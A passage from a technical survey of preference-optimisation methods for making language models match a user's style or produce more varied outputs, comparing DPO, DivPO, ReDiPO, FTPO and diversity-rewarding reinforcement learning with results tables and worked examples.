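Plain DPO scored lower on ROUGE-L than even the shared adapter it started from, on all four datasets. GAP-DPO scored highest on all four, but it has an advantage because it selects its pairs by the same kind of overlap that ROUGE-L measures. DICE has no such advantage and still beat plain DPO on every dataset. This suggests that the problem was the contrast between a person's text and a model's text, rather than DPO itself.

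One possible reason is that the model had already trained on the same user texts for five epochs. DPO may have had little room to make those texts more likely, so it could widen the margin mainly by making the model's own samples less likely. Because all users shared one adapter, the chosen and rejected responses also largely contrasted people with models in general, and each user's individual style had to come from examples in the prompt.

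The two studies seem to disagree about CoPe, but they trained very differently. The table compares the DPO step on abstracts.

| Setting | Bu and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mistral-7B | LLaMA2-7B |
| Adapter | One per user | One for all users |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |
| Epochs of DPO | 1 | 5 |
| β | 0.05 | 1 |
| ROUGE-L before and after | 0.218, 0.230 | 0.190, 0.107 |

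Jin and colleagues used ten times the learning rate for five times as many epochs. A short run at a low learning rate, with the model's own text as negatives, may bring the model closer to the user's style, while a longer run may overshoot that style and make the writing worse. Nobody has tested this by changing only the length of training, but it would fit the earlier analysis of SPIN, in which the result depends heavily on when training stops.

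### Overlap is a weak test of fidelity

On the books data, plain DPO scored lower than OPPU on ROUGE-L (0.1353 against 0.1561) but higher on METEOR (0.3137 against 0.2537). Both metrics compare the model's text with the user's by combining precision, the share of the model's words that match, with recall, the share of the user's words that the model covers. ROUGE-L usually weights the two equally, whereas the original METEOR gives recall nine times the weight of precision.

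Longer output could therefore explain the disagreement. In a simplified example, a user wrote a 100-word review, and both scores are counts of matching words.

| Model's review | Matching words | Precision | Recall | Equal weight | Recall-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 200 words | 40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

The longer review scores lower on one metric and higher on METEOR, but neither metric measures whether it sounds like the user. If the longer output caused the rise in METEOR, that rise is not evidence of better fidelity.

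The fall in ROUGE-L doesn't clearly prove worse fidelity either. Most of the overlap comes from the subject and common words, and even the user's second attempt at the same review might score only modestly against the first. Jin and colleagues describe their gains as better stylistic fidelity, but they measure their main results with these overlap scores.

Counting how often the user and the model each add a tag such as "(PHOTOS)" to headlines would test more directly whether the model had learned the user's habit or was overusing it. In an example from Bu and colleagues' study, the user's own headline about a series of photographs ended with that tag. CoPe's headline did too, but the one from the user's adapter alone didn't. A single tag barely affects the overlap with one headline, but regular readers might recognise the habit.

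## Common answers as negatives when the aim is variety

Training for variety has no specific target, unlike training to match a character or a user. If someone wants ten different stories, even a good one becomes a problem when the model gives it too often. Methods that aim for variety therefore choose negatives from a model's common answers, whatever those are.

### Rare good answers against common poor ones

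Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, set out to make all good answers to a prompt about equally likely. DPO pairs often set the highest-scoring answer against the lowest-scoring one, which does nothing for other answers that are nearly as good. Their method, DivPO, keeps the DPO loss and changes only the selection of pairs:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
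2. The program measures the range from the lowest score to the highest. Answers within a fraction $\rho$ of that range from the top form the good set, and answers within $\rho$ of the bottom form the poor set.
3. The rarest answer in the good set becomes the chosen response.
4. The commonest answer in the poor set becomes the rejected response.

At $\rho = 0$ the method is ordinary best-against-worst DPO, and at $\rho = 0.5$ every answer falls into one set or the other. "Rare" can mean that the model gives the answer a low probability, that its words seldom occur in the rest of the set, or that a judge model rates it as unusual.

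Here is an invented pool of notes to Ruth.

| Note | Reward | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| We can't thank you enough for looking after Biscuit! | 1.0 | −14 |
| Thank you so much for taking such wonderful care of Biscuit! | 0.9 | −12 |
| Biscuit came home fatter and misses your fence. Thank you. | 0.8 | −40 |
| Thanks for the dog thing. | 0.3 | −15 |
| Thank Biscuit you for the kindly | 0.0 | −45 |

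Best-against-worst DPO would choose the first note and reject the last. With $\rho = 0.3$, DivPO chooses the note about the fence and rejects "Thanks for the dog thing." The second note, which is the most likely, is neither chosen nor rejected, because its reward is too high for the poor set. DivPO therefore weakens a good default only indirectly, by making rarer good answers more probable.

### When every valid answer earns the same reward

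Rewards sometimes can't separate good answers from poor ones. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person as a short structured record with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Any correctly formatted record earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. The original model named the person Astrid in more than 10% of its outputs.

All valid records have the same reward, so commonness alone decides which record in a pair loses. In one version, the program picks an attribute at random, such as the name, and prefers a record with a rare value to one with a common value. A valid record can therefore lose because it contains a common name, such as Astrid. These pairs contain no information about the format, so the researchers added pairs that prefer a random valid record to a random invalid one to maintain quality.

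They then drew 10,000 records from each model and, for each attribute, divided the number of distinct values by the number of valid records. "Online" means the model wrote new answers for the pairs at every step.

| Method | First names | Cities | Occupations | Average | Valid records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 30.5% | 13.8% | 27.9% | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 23.0% | 10.4% | 27.9% | 20.4% | 99.3% |
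| DivPO (by frequency) | 49.7% | 27.9% | 57.5% | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DPO | 11.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Online DivPO (by frequency) | 52.0% | 45.4% | 65.0% | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Online DivPO's average is 30 percentage points higher than the original model's. It is also more than six times online DPO's average, a difference of almost 46 points. GPT-4o did worse than any of them, producing about 38 different occupations in 10,000 records.

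The measure favors models that often get the format wrong, because they produce fewer valid records and names repeat more as a sample grows. The original Llama produced only about 4,550 valid records, with roughly 1,390 different names. The model after offline DPO used about 2,280 different names, so its lower percentage doesn't show that its names became less varied. DivPO's gain over the original is probably larger than the table suggests, for the same reason. Online DivPO produced about 5,200 different first names, but nobody checked how many are real names. The reward model's average score hardly varied between methods.

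Fresh samples helped DivPO but hurt DPO. When a model trains on its own output, its training data narrows as its output does, which would explain the DPO result. For DivPO, fresh samples provide a stopping point, as new negatives can in SPIN. Once a rare name becomes more common than Astrid, the newest pairs train the model against that name. Lanchantin and colleagues used offline DivPO models from only 50 to 100 training steps, which left less time to overshoot.

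### Choosing the threshold

Most requests have better and worse answers, and for these requests $\rho$ controls how much quality a developer gives up for variety. Lanchantin and colleagues asked models for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. They drew 16 responses per title, so a model could use at most 80 different words. The scores and wins in the table come from a reward model.

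| Training | Different words | Average reward | Wins against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 47.8 | 0.118 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.176 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.01 | 26.2 | 0.175 | 88% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 34.3 | 0.172 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 54.3 | 0.165 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 72.1 | 0.145 | 40% |

The paper's headline result is a 74.6% increase in diversity over DPO with "similar win rates". That increase comes from the row with $\rho = 0.3$, where the win rate is 16 points lower than DPO's. At $\rho = 0.1$ the win rates match, and diversity increases by 10%.

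For the title "The Eyes of the World", DPO's lists contained 31 different words and DivPO's contained 58, with the same average reward. Many of the added words, such as "ominous", "enigmatic" and "prophecy", were similar in kind. The original Llama, which had no DivPO training, then turned the keyword lists into one-paragraph stories, so all the variety had to come from the keywords. In the printed samples for "The City of Lost Sounds", stories from both sets of keywords use the phrase "the air was alive" in their openings. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that even models with diversity-preserving training wrote stories that converged on the same types of opening and the same emotional arcs.

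On general requests from real users, DivPO mostly preserved variety that DPO removed. The original model used 1,393 different words per prompt across 32 answers, DPO reduced this to 995, and DivPO with $\rho = 0.4$ reached 1,455. With smaller values of $\rho$, the count was somewhat below the original model's. Quality rose about as much as under DPO, with length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo of 42.3% and 41.3%, a gap smaller than the standard error. At $\rho = 0.5$ the win rate fell to 31.3% and the answers were about twice as long as DPO's. Length may be part of the problem, since total log-probability falls with every added word, which makes long answers look rare. *Diverse, not Short* controls for this by matching answer lengths within each pair.

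How much variety preference training removes also depends on how variety is measured. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* counted functionally different responses from the same Llama model and found that their number did not collapse after preference training and sometimes increased.

### When the pool has no good alternative

A program can choose a rare answer only if it appears in the pool of samples. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 15% chance of appearing in 16 samples and a 63% chance in 100. At a probability of 0.1%, the chance is below 10% even in 100 samples. If post-training has suppressed the alternatives that far, DivPO can only pick the least typical of several near copies.

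In one example from *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to invent a monster for a game in which a child falls into an underground world. All ten answers were translucent child spirits, with names like Hollow Glimmer and Glimmerwraith, and their backstories repeatedly dealt with a lost child's emotions.

Their method, ReDiPO, takes missing answers from the base model, the version that existed before post-training:

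1. The base model and the post-trained model each write 16 answers to a prompt.
2. The post-trained model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, keeping the subject and the facts.
3. Filters remove unsafe answers and those with a reward more than 15% below the post-trained model's average for that prompt.
4. Each remaining answer gets a diversity score, which is one minus its cosine similarity to the nearest other answer in the pool.
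5. The program pairs answers with similar rewards, makes the one with the higher diversity score the chosen response, and keeps the quarter of the pairs with the widest gap in diversity.

Training then uses ordinary DPO. Because the two halves have similar rewards, a good default answer can be the rejected response. DivPO usually prevents this by splitting responses by reward. In the pool of notes to Ruth, "Thank you so much for taking such wonderful care of Biscuit!" could be the rejected response and the note about the fence could be the chosen one.

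The next table gives the average number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench. Every trained model started from the post-trained version.

| Model | Post-trained | DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 | 8.78 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 | 8.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 | 8.79 |

ReDiPO raised the count by 134%, 33% and 44%, while DivPO changed it by 0%, −6% and −4%. On general requests, Lanchantin and colleagues' own DivPO models also ended up close to where they started. Their large gains over the original came from the persona task, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Prompting was less effective than ReDiPO. When Samuel and colleagues told the post-trained models to give unusual answers, the counts rose only to 3.75, 6.34 and 5.21.

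Performance dropped little on most tests. Qwen's conversation score fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10, and Llama's accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 74% to 68%. The other models' scores on those tests stayed about the same or improved slightly, and all three models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests.

Samuel and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using OLMo.

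| Version | Distinct answers |
|---|---|
| Full method | 7.43 |
| No quality filter | 7.21 |
| Pairs not matched on reward | 7.18 |
| Base answers not rewritten | 6.64 |
| Random pairs | 5.76 |
| No training | 5.57 |

Training on random pairs from a pool that still contained base-model answers added almost no variety, so having the alternatives in the data isn't enough. The choice of which answer is rejected matters most. Matching on reward contributed little to variety, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between ReDiPO and DivPO.

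That leaves the base-model answers as the obvious explanation, but every version used some of them. ReDiPO also differs from the DivPO baseline in measuring rarity by the distance between embeddings instead of the model's own probabilities. Applying ReDiPO's selection to 32 answers from the post-trained model alone would separate the effect of the base-model answers from that of the rarity measure. For some prompts, such a pool would contain more than one answer. When asked to name a style of combat sport ten times, the post-trained Llama answered boxing eight times, karate once and judo once. It answered boxing ten times after DPO, eight times after DivPO and four times after ReDiPO.

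The monsters also became more varied. ReDiPO's ten included a watcher made of fractured glass, a spider and a sighing stone. But seven of the ten names still contained "Glimmer" or "Gloom", while the base model's monsters had names like Chasmbringer. The rewriting step may be the cause, because it puts words the post-trained model tends to use into the answers that are marked as preferred in training.

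Instruction tuning can also restore a base model's variety without negative examples. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses it to teach a model to mark off passages in which it writes more like a base model. Annotators rated this model's output more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3% of cases.

### Weighting pairs by novelty

Another approach keeps the existing pairs and gives some of them more influence. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, multiply each pair's DPO loss by a score $\delta_w$ for the chosen response:

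$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\delta_w\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The score, called deviation, measures how much a pair's chosen response differs from the other responses to the same prompt. Those responses are other training examples, not a model's defaults. A pair with a score of 0.6 counts three times as much as one with a score of 0.2. The higher weight also strengthens the push against the pair's rejected response, whether or not that response is generic.

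The effect of the weights depends on whether the pairs ever disagree. Suppose answer $a$ beats answer $b$ in $n_{ab}$ pairs and loses to it in $n_{ba}$, and the two answers have weights $w_a$ and $w_b$. The calculation used earlier for SPIN then gives an ideal margin of

$$\beta\,\big[\Delta(a)-\Delta(b)\big] = \log\frac{n_{ab}}{n_{ba}} + \log\frac{w_a}{w_b}$$

A weight therefore acts like a bonus of $\log w$ added to the answer's reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the weight would multiply an answer's odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, if training converged. But if $a$ wins every comparison, the optimal margin is infinite with or without weights, and the weights affect only how quickly training moves towards it.

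According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, models trained this way wrote 23% more diverse texts, but their quality scores fell by 5%. One prompt began with a line of dialogue about a trembling new king. GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous rulers, while the much smaller trained Llama also wrote about bear princes and set a ghost story underwater.

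The drawbacks are easier to see outside fiction. Samuel and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same 5,500 prompts with ReDiPO and with diversified DPO, which used human-written stories as the chosen responses. Diversified DPO gave more distinct answers (6.83 against 5.88), but the model trained with it followed precise instructions only 57% of the time, against 82% for ReDiPO. It also complied with 30% of harmful requests, against 7.5% for ReDiPO and 4% for the original model. The human stories may be responsible for much of this, since ReDiPO uses rewriting and safety filters to keep such differences out of the pairs.

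Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extend the weight to a sum of four scores for the chosen response, each with its own adjustable strength:

- Diversity is the average distance from the other preferred responses to the prompt.
- Novelty compares how far apart in meaning a response's words are with the figure for the other preferred responses. The formula takes the absolute difference, so a response with unusually similar words also counts as novel.
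- Surprise is the response's perplexity under another language model.
- Quality is a reward model's score.

The dataset contains over 200,000 rated human responses to more than 30 psychological tests of creativity. These were used to make 42,058 pairs in which the higher-rated response is preferred. People wrote both responses in each pair, so the negative is a less creative human answer, not a model's default. Since each response has a single fixed rating, no two pairs contradict each other, and the weights on the pairs should mainly affect how fast the model learns.

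Each version scored highest on the dimension added to its loss, which is unsurprising because training and testing used the same formulas. Plain DPO on these pairs already beat the existing models, including GPT-4o, so part of the improvement comes from the data and not the weights. In blind human comparisons, the version with diversity, novelty and surprise beat every baseline, and adding the quality score made it slightly less successful. The 320 comparisons covered 20 pairings of models, or about 16 each, all on four sentence-completion prompts.

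Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic responses even when not asked for them. The data include tests of malevolent creativity, in which a nastier idea can earn a higher rating.

### Rejecting the first token of a phrase

An overused name in a story, such as "Glimmermaw" for a monster, needs a smaller correction than a story about the wrong monster. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) identifies overused words and phrases by comparing 2,000 pieces of a model's fiction with human writing. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" occurred 85,513 times as often as in human text. The overused words and phrases differ between model families, so each family needs its own list.

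Their sampler removes these phrases as the model writes. When a listed phrase appears, the sampler returns to the phrase's first token, makes that token less probable and samples again. At a moderate setting it divides the probability by 100, which still allows "tapestry" when a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and no other word fits. This backtracking slowed text generation by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000.

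Each correction also yields a training example. If a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model continues with "Elara", the text before the name becomes the prompt. The first token of "Elara" becomes the rejected response, and several plausible alternatives, such as "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde", become the chosen ones. Rejecting "Elara" alone would mostly raise the probability of the next most likely name, so using several chosen names helps to avoid a new default.

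The training method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), works on the logits at that one position. If $z_r$ is the rejected token's logit and $z_c$ that of an alternative, each alternative contributes a loss of

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,m-(z_c-z_r)}\big)$$

FTPO averages these losses with weights that fall to zero once an alternative leads by the margin $m$, which is 2 by default. Two further terms penalise changes from the starting model's logits. One tolerates small changes to the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens, and the other penalises any change to those of the rest of the vocabulary.

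FTPO differs from DPO mainly in its cut-off. Suppose "Elara" starts 3 logits ahead of "Freya". FTPO stops pushing when "Freya" leads by 2 logits, which makes "Freya" about 7 times as likely as "Elara". At that point, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would still push with about 76% of its original strength.

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma with both losses on the same single-token examples, except that DPO could use only one alternative per example. Models graded the writing. "Vocabulary" combines several measures of word variety, scaled so that the original model scores 100.

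| Method | Banned phrases | Occurrences removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | – | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

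FTPO removed more of the phrases than DPO and did far less damage. The stopping rule may explain part of DPO's damage, because training with both methods continued until the model ranked 85% of the examples correctly, and with DPO the writing had begun to deteriorate at about 40%. Raising $\beta$ to 1 reduced the damage but also cut suppression by 15.9%. Llama 3.3 70B began to repeat itself when trained with FTPO, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, which removed 66% of the phrases.

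Varying FTPO's own settings gives better evidence for its limits than the comparison with DPO does.

| Setting | Occurrences removed | Writing quality | Change in rejected logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 85% | 67.9 | −3.9 |
| Margin raised from 2 to 16 | 98% | 19.6 | −7.0 |
| No penalty on chosen and rejected logits | 95% | 39.7 | −8.3 |
| Strong penalty on them | 56% | 69.7 | −1.5 |

Removing the last few occurrences of the common answers eliminated most of the writing quality. The loss included the preferred alternatives in every run, so a good chosen response was not enough to prevent this damage when training against the common answers continued too long.

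### Whole responses and single tokens

Both Antislop losses reject one token at a time, so those results don't show whether single tokens make better negatives than whole responses. Rejecting whole responses can teach a model to stop writing about lost children, because the idea is what those responses have in common. No single token begins an idea, so a model with "Elara" on its list could write the same story about Nadia. Even overused phrases can get through, since "voice barely above a whisper" has many close variants that aren't on any list.

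FTPO removed 83% to 92% of Gemma's listed phrases, but the model's vocabulary score stayed between 95 and 101. The model used fewer of its stock phrases without using a wider range of words. Paech and colleagues did not count how many different plots it wrote for one prompt.

Whole responses are imprecise negative examples. If a 300-word story is rejected because its heroine is called Elara, training also lowers the probability of the other 299 words, including the good ones, except where the chosen story has the same words in the same context. A single-token example doesn't penalize the words before the name.

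FTPO also gives the chosen and rejected tokens the same context, so their direct effects on the other logits cancel. Shared parameters can still make an unwanted word more likely, as with "No" and "Never". FTPO helps prevent this with a penalty on the rest of the vocabulary, which DPO lacks.

Rejecting the first token of "It's not X, it's Y" could also discourage the many harmless sentences that begin with the same word. For this construction, Paech and colleagues report results for the sampler, which waits for the whole pattern to appear before backtracking. In a test on Qwen3-4B, it removed every instance.

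Qwen's monster stories had both kinds of fault. ReDiPO's whole-response negatives replaced most of the plots about lost children, and a list containing "Glimmer" and "Gloom" might reduce the repeated names. Nobody has yet combined the two methods.

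## Penalising closeness to the default in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own responses, and the reward falls as a response gets closer to the model's defaults. No one has to choose a rejected response for each prompt. The result depends on how the reward combines distance from the defaults with quality, and on the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from those same defaults.

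### Multiplying distance by quality

Albalak and colleagues collected and stored eight responses per prompt from Qwen3-8B before training it. During training, each new response $y_i$ earns

$$r_i = Q_i \cdot D_i \cdot \mathrm{Dev}_i$$

$Q_i$ is a quality score between 0 and 1, $D_i$ is the response's mean distance from the others in its GRPO group, and $\mathrm{Dev}_i$ is its mean distance from the stored defaults. The table applies this to four notes to Ruth with invented scores and omits $D_i$ to keep the arithmetic short.

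| Note | Quality | Distance from defaults | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank you so much for taking such wonderful care of Biscuit! | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.66 |
| Thanks for having the dog. I owe you one. | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.26 | +0.31 |
| Biscuit came home fatter and misses your fence. Thank you. | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | +1.48 |
| Thank Biscuit you for the kindly | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | −1.13 |

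The stock note has the highest quality but a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. The stored defaults are used only to measure distance, not as rejected text, so training lowers the probability of only what the policy has just written.

Multiplying also keeps the garbled note in last place, because its near-zero quality makes the product small despite its large distance. If the reward were quality plus $w$ times distance, the garbled note would score higher than the one about the fence whenever $w$ exceeded 2.2. A product has no such weight to choose, since multiplying it by a constant has no effect once GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

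That division causes a different problem when a policy has already narrowed. Suppose all four notes are near copies of the stock one, with quality 0.95 and distances of 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The last note gets an advantage of about +1.5, as large as the fence note's in the table, though it may differ from the others only in having a longer greeting. A rule that only marked notes as generic or not would give no signal here.

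### The conflict with the KL penalty

Closeness to the default can also be measured without embeddings, by the log-probability of a response under the reference model. Subtracting $\lambda$ times this quantity from the ordinary reward $r$ gives the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the earlier formula for the best policy, the extra term contributes a factor of $\exp(-\tfrac{\lambda}{\beta}\log\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the power $-\lambda/\beta$. The two powers of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ combine:

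$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1-\lambda/\beta}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose again that the reference model is a hundred times as likely to write the generic note to Ruth as the specific one, and that both notes earn the same reward.

| λ | Exponent on the reference | Odds of generic to specific |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 0.5β | 0.5 | 10 to 1 |
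| β | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 1.5β | −0.5 | 1 to 10 |

When $\lambda < \beta$, the penalty weakens the default's influence. When $\lambda = \beta$, the default has no influence, and only the reward separates two answers. When $\lambda > \beta$, the exponent is negative, so the objective favours a text more the less probable it was under the reference.

That includes text that was improbable for good reason. Suppose an answer has a reference probability of 0.7 and a meaningless string has one of $10^{-9}$. At $\lambda = 1.5\beta$ and equal rewards, the best policy makes the string about 26,000 times as likely as the answer. The two become equally likely only when the string's reward is about $10\beta$ lower. With $\beta = 0.1$, that gap is about 1, so if rewards run from 0 to 1, a string with the lowest reward is about as likely as an answer with the highest. The chatbots of 2015 had similar trouble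 when the penalty on likely replies was too large.

Even $\lambda = \beta$ is less safe than the table suggests, because there are far more meaningless strings than sensible notes. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens. If $10^{30}$ of them are sensible, the sensible ones need a reward $147\beta$ higher than the rest to receive half of the probability, which is almost 15 points at $\beta = 0.1$. A real run would probably stop long before reaching this solution, and a policy that never samples gibberish can't be rewarded for it, but longer training moves the policy towards it.

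Embedding distance limits the damage because it can't exceed 1. Under a reward without the log-probability term, the string needs a reward about $20\beta$ higher than the answer's to match it overall. That is 2 points at $\beta = 0.1$, more than a product of scores between 0 and 1 can provide, but only 0.2 at $\beta = 0.01$. But GRPO divides the reward by the standard deviation, which has roughly the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by it. The standard deviation is 0.17 in the first group of notes and 0.008 in the group of near copies, so the KL penalty is about twenty times weaker, relative to the reward, for the near copies.

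### Penalising the current policy's favourites

In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyse this objective for problems with checkable answers. The penalty in their theory uses the starting model's log-probability, but in their experiments they use the log-probability under a recent copy of the policy, which they found more stable.

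The formula suggests one reason. If the penalty uses the policy's own log-probability, the best policy becomes

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta+\lambda}\Big)$$

Because this exponent is positive for every $\lambda$, the penalty can bring the odds between two answers closer to even but never reverse them. The meaningless string still needs a reward $20\beta$ higher than the answer's. But the penalty also reduces the reward's influence, and it applies to whatever the policy currently writes most rather than to the original default.

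Spreading probability indiscriminately can still lower accuracy. Gai and colleagues tested a general bonus for spreading probability, using Pass@8, the share of problems for which at least one of eight attempts is correct. The bonus raised Pass@8 by 3.4% on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, but lowered it by 6.0% on mathematics problems. Variety was more useful on Countdown because its problems had more correct solutions. The researchers had found an average of 15.7 different ones per Countdown problem and 3.7 per mathematics problem.

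To fix this, they give the bonus only to correct answers and apply the opposite term to wrong ones. On mathematics, this beat plain GRPO by 0.2% to 2.9% with one attempt and by 0.5% to 6.7% with 64 attempts. The diversity inequality in their supporting theorem seems to be reversed under their own definition, so the experiments are the better evidence.

This also deals with the meaningless string, which earns no bonus for being rare because it is wrong. But a thank-you note has no correct answer to check against, so a developer needs another way to decide which notes should earn a bonus for being different.

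### A quality gate

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a reward model for that test in a method called MoDA. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt five times and the reward model scores the answers. Their scores set a threshold for the prompt:

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s})$$

Here $s_{\min}$, $\bar{s}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest, mean and highest of the five scores. If these are 2, 5 and 8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. A new response earns a bonus for its distance from the nearest other response in the group only if it scores above the threshold. The default answers therefore set a minimum standard rather than serving as examples to avoid.

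MoDA also adds one of six numbered roles to the prompt, such as "You are role 3", and trains the model to answer differently in each role. Without a role, the model is meant to answer as usual, so a user can choose between a single answer and a varied set.

The next table compares rewards for Qwen3-8B. Diversity is the mean pairwise distance on open-ended prompts, and accuracy is the average over seven general tests with the roles switched on.

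| Reward | Diversity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.131 | 61.8% |
| Diversity only | 0.993 | 10.7% |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 1 | 0.204 | 68.0% |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 10 | 0.976 | 5.7% |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 100 | 0.970 | 5.4% |
| MoDA (gated diversity, weight 100) | 0.257 | 71.6% |

The simple sum stops producing usable answers at a diversity weight somewhere between 1 and 10. MoDA keeps its accuracy with a weight of 100, but its measured diversity is much lower than in the ungated runs, which suggests that most of the distance in those runs came from bad answers. With twice as much training, MoDA's diversity reached 0.482.

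The gate works only as well as the reward model it relies on. On NoveltyBench, quality scores fell from 4.90 to 3.39 for Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode and from 4.14 to 2.70 for GLM-4-9B. The reward model gives long answers higher scores, and during training for variety GLM-4-9B had learned to open with needless stock preambles such as "As a model...". Deleting these preambles raised its quality score by about 0.6 points.

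When asked for a well-received book, the ordinary Qwen model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in all six sampled answers. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four had "night" in the title (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*). A reader would notice this pattern even though an embedding model may place the books far apart.

### Adding deviation to two existing methods

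Neither of these methods rewards distance from stored defaults. Albalak and colleagues tested such a reward more directly by training Qwen3-8B on about 21,000 open-ended prompts with two methods, each with and without the deviation term.

The first, diversified GRPO, adapts the novelty-weighted DPO loss from the previous section, with the reward $Q_i \cdot D_i$. The second, DARLING (2025), measures diversity with a classifier that groups responses by meaning. A response's diversity score is the share of the other responses that fall outside its class. If five of eight notes to Ruth are interchangeable thank-yous, each of them scores 3/7, while a note unlike any other scores 1.

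The researchers then drew 64 answers to each of NoveltyBench's 100 prompts. The last column of the table counts the distinct answers among those that are at least as good as the starting model's average for the prompt and at least 0.2 from the nearest of 64 default answers.

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Distinct answers | Distinct after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.5 | 12.3 | 18.1 | – |
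| Diversified GRPO | 87.5 | 26.0 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| Diversified GRPO with deviation | 77.3 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 11.7 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| DARLING with deviation | 88.4 | 18.0 | 28.1 | 16.4 |

With diversified GRPO, the deviation term raised the diversity score but lowered quality by ten points. The number of distinct answers did not show the increase that the diversity score would suggest. It fell, though the confidence intervals overlap, so the fall could be chance. The model had turned to very short answers. When a prompt asked for a reputed job, one answer was just "leadership, vision, execution", which the judge scored 17 out of 100.

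DARLING lost about half as much quality, gained distinct answers, and had far more answers pass the filter. Its use of common function words, such as "the" and "of", also moved further from the starting model's than diversified GRPO's did. Those words depend little on the topic, so some of DARLING's extra distance is probably a change of style.

The two methods score quality differently, which may explain part of the gap. Diversified GRPO passes the reward model's score through a logistic curve centred on −5. A response with a score of 0 already gets $Q = 0.993$, so further improvement can add at most 0.007. DARLING multiplies by the raw score, so the reward keeps rising as answers improve. This difference would also explain why Albalak and colleagues could not fix diversified GRPO by raising $Q$ to a higher power. Squaring 0.993 gives 0.987, which hardly changes the incentive, and quality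 stayed between 76.5 and 80.1 at every power they tried.

Training time also affects the results. DARLING ran for ten epochs, following its original recipe, while diversified GRPO ran for two. After two epochs, DARLING with deviation had only 1.2 distinct answers left after filtering. After six, it had 14.7, and its quality was 93.1, higher than the starting model's. The last four epochs added fewer than two answers to that count and lowered quality by almost five points, so stopping at six would probably be better.

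### Larger groups

A larger group lets the policy sample more responses per prompt, which might help it find good answers far from the default. Albalak and colleagues tested this with diversified GRPO and the deviation term.

| Responses per group | Deviation | Diversity | Quality | Distinct answers | Distinct after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25.6 | 34.0 | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
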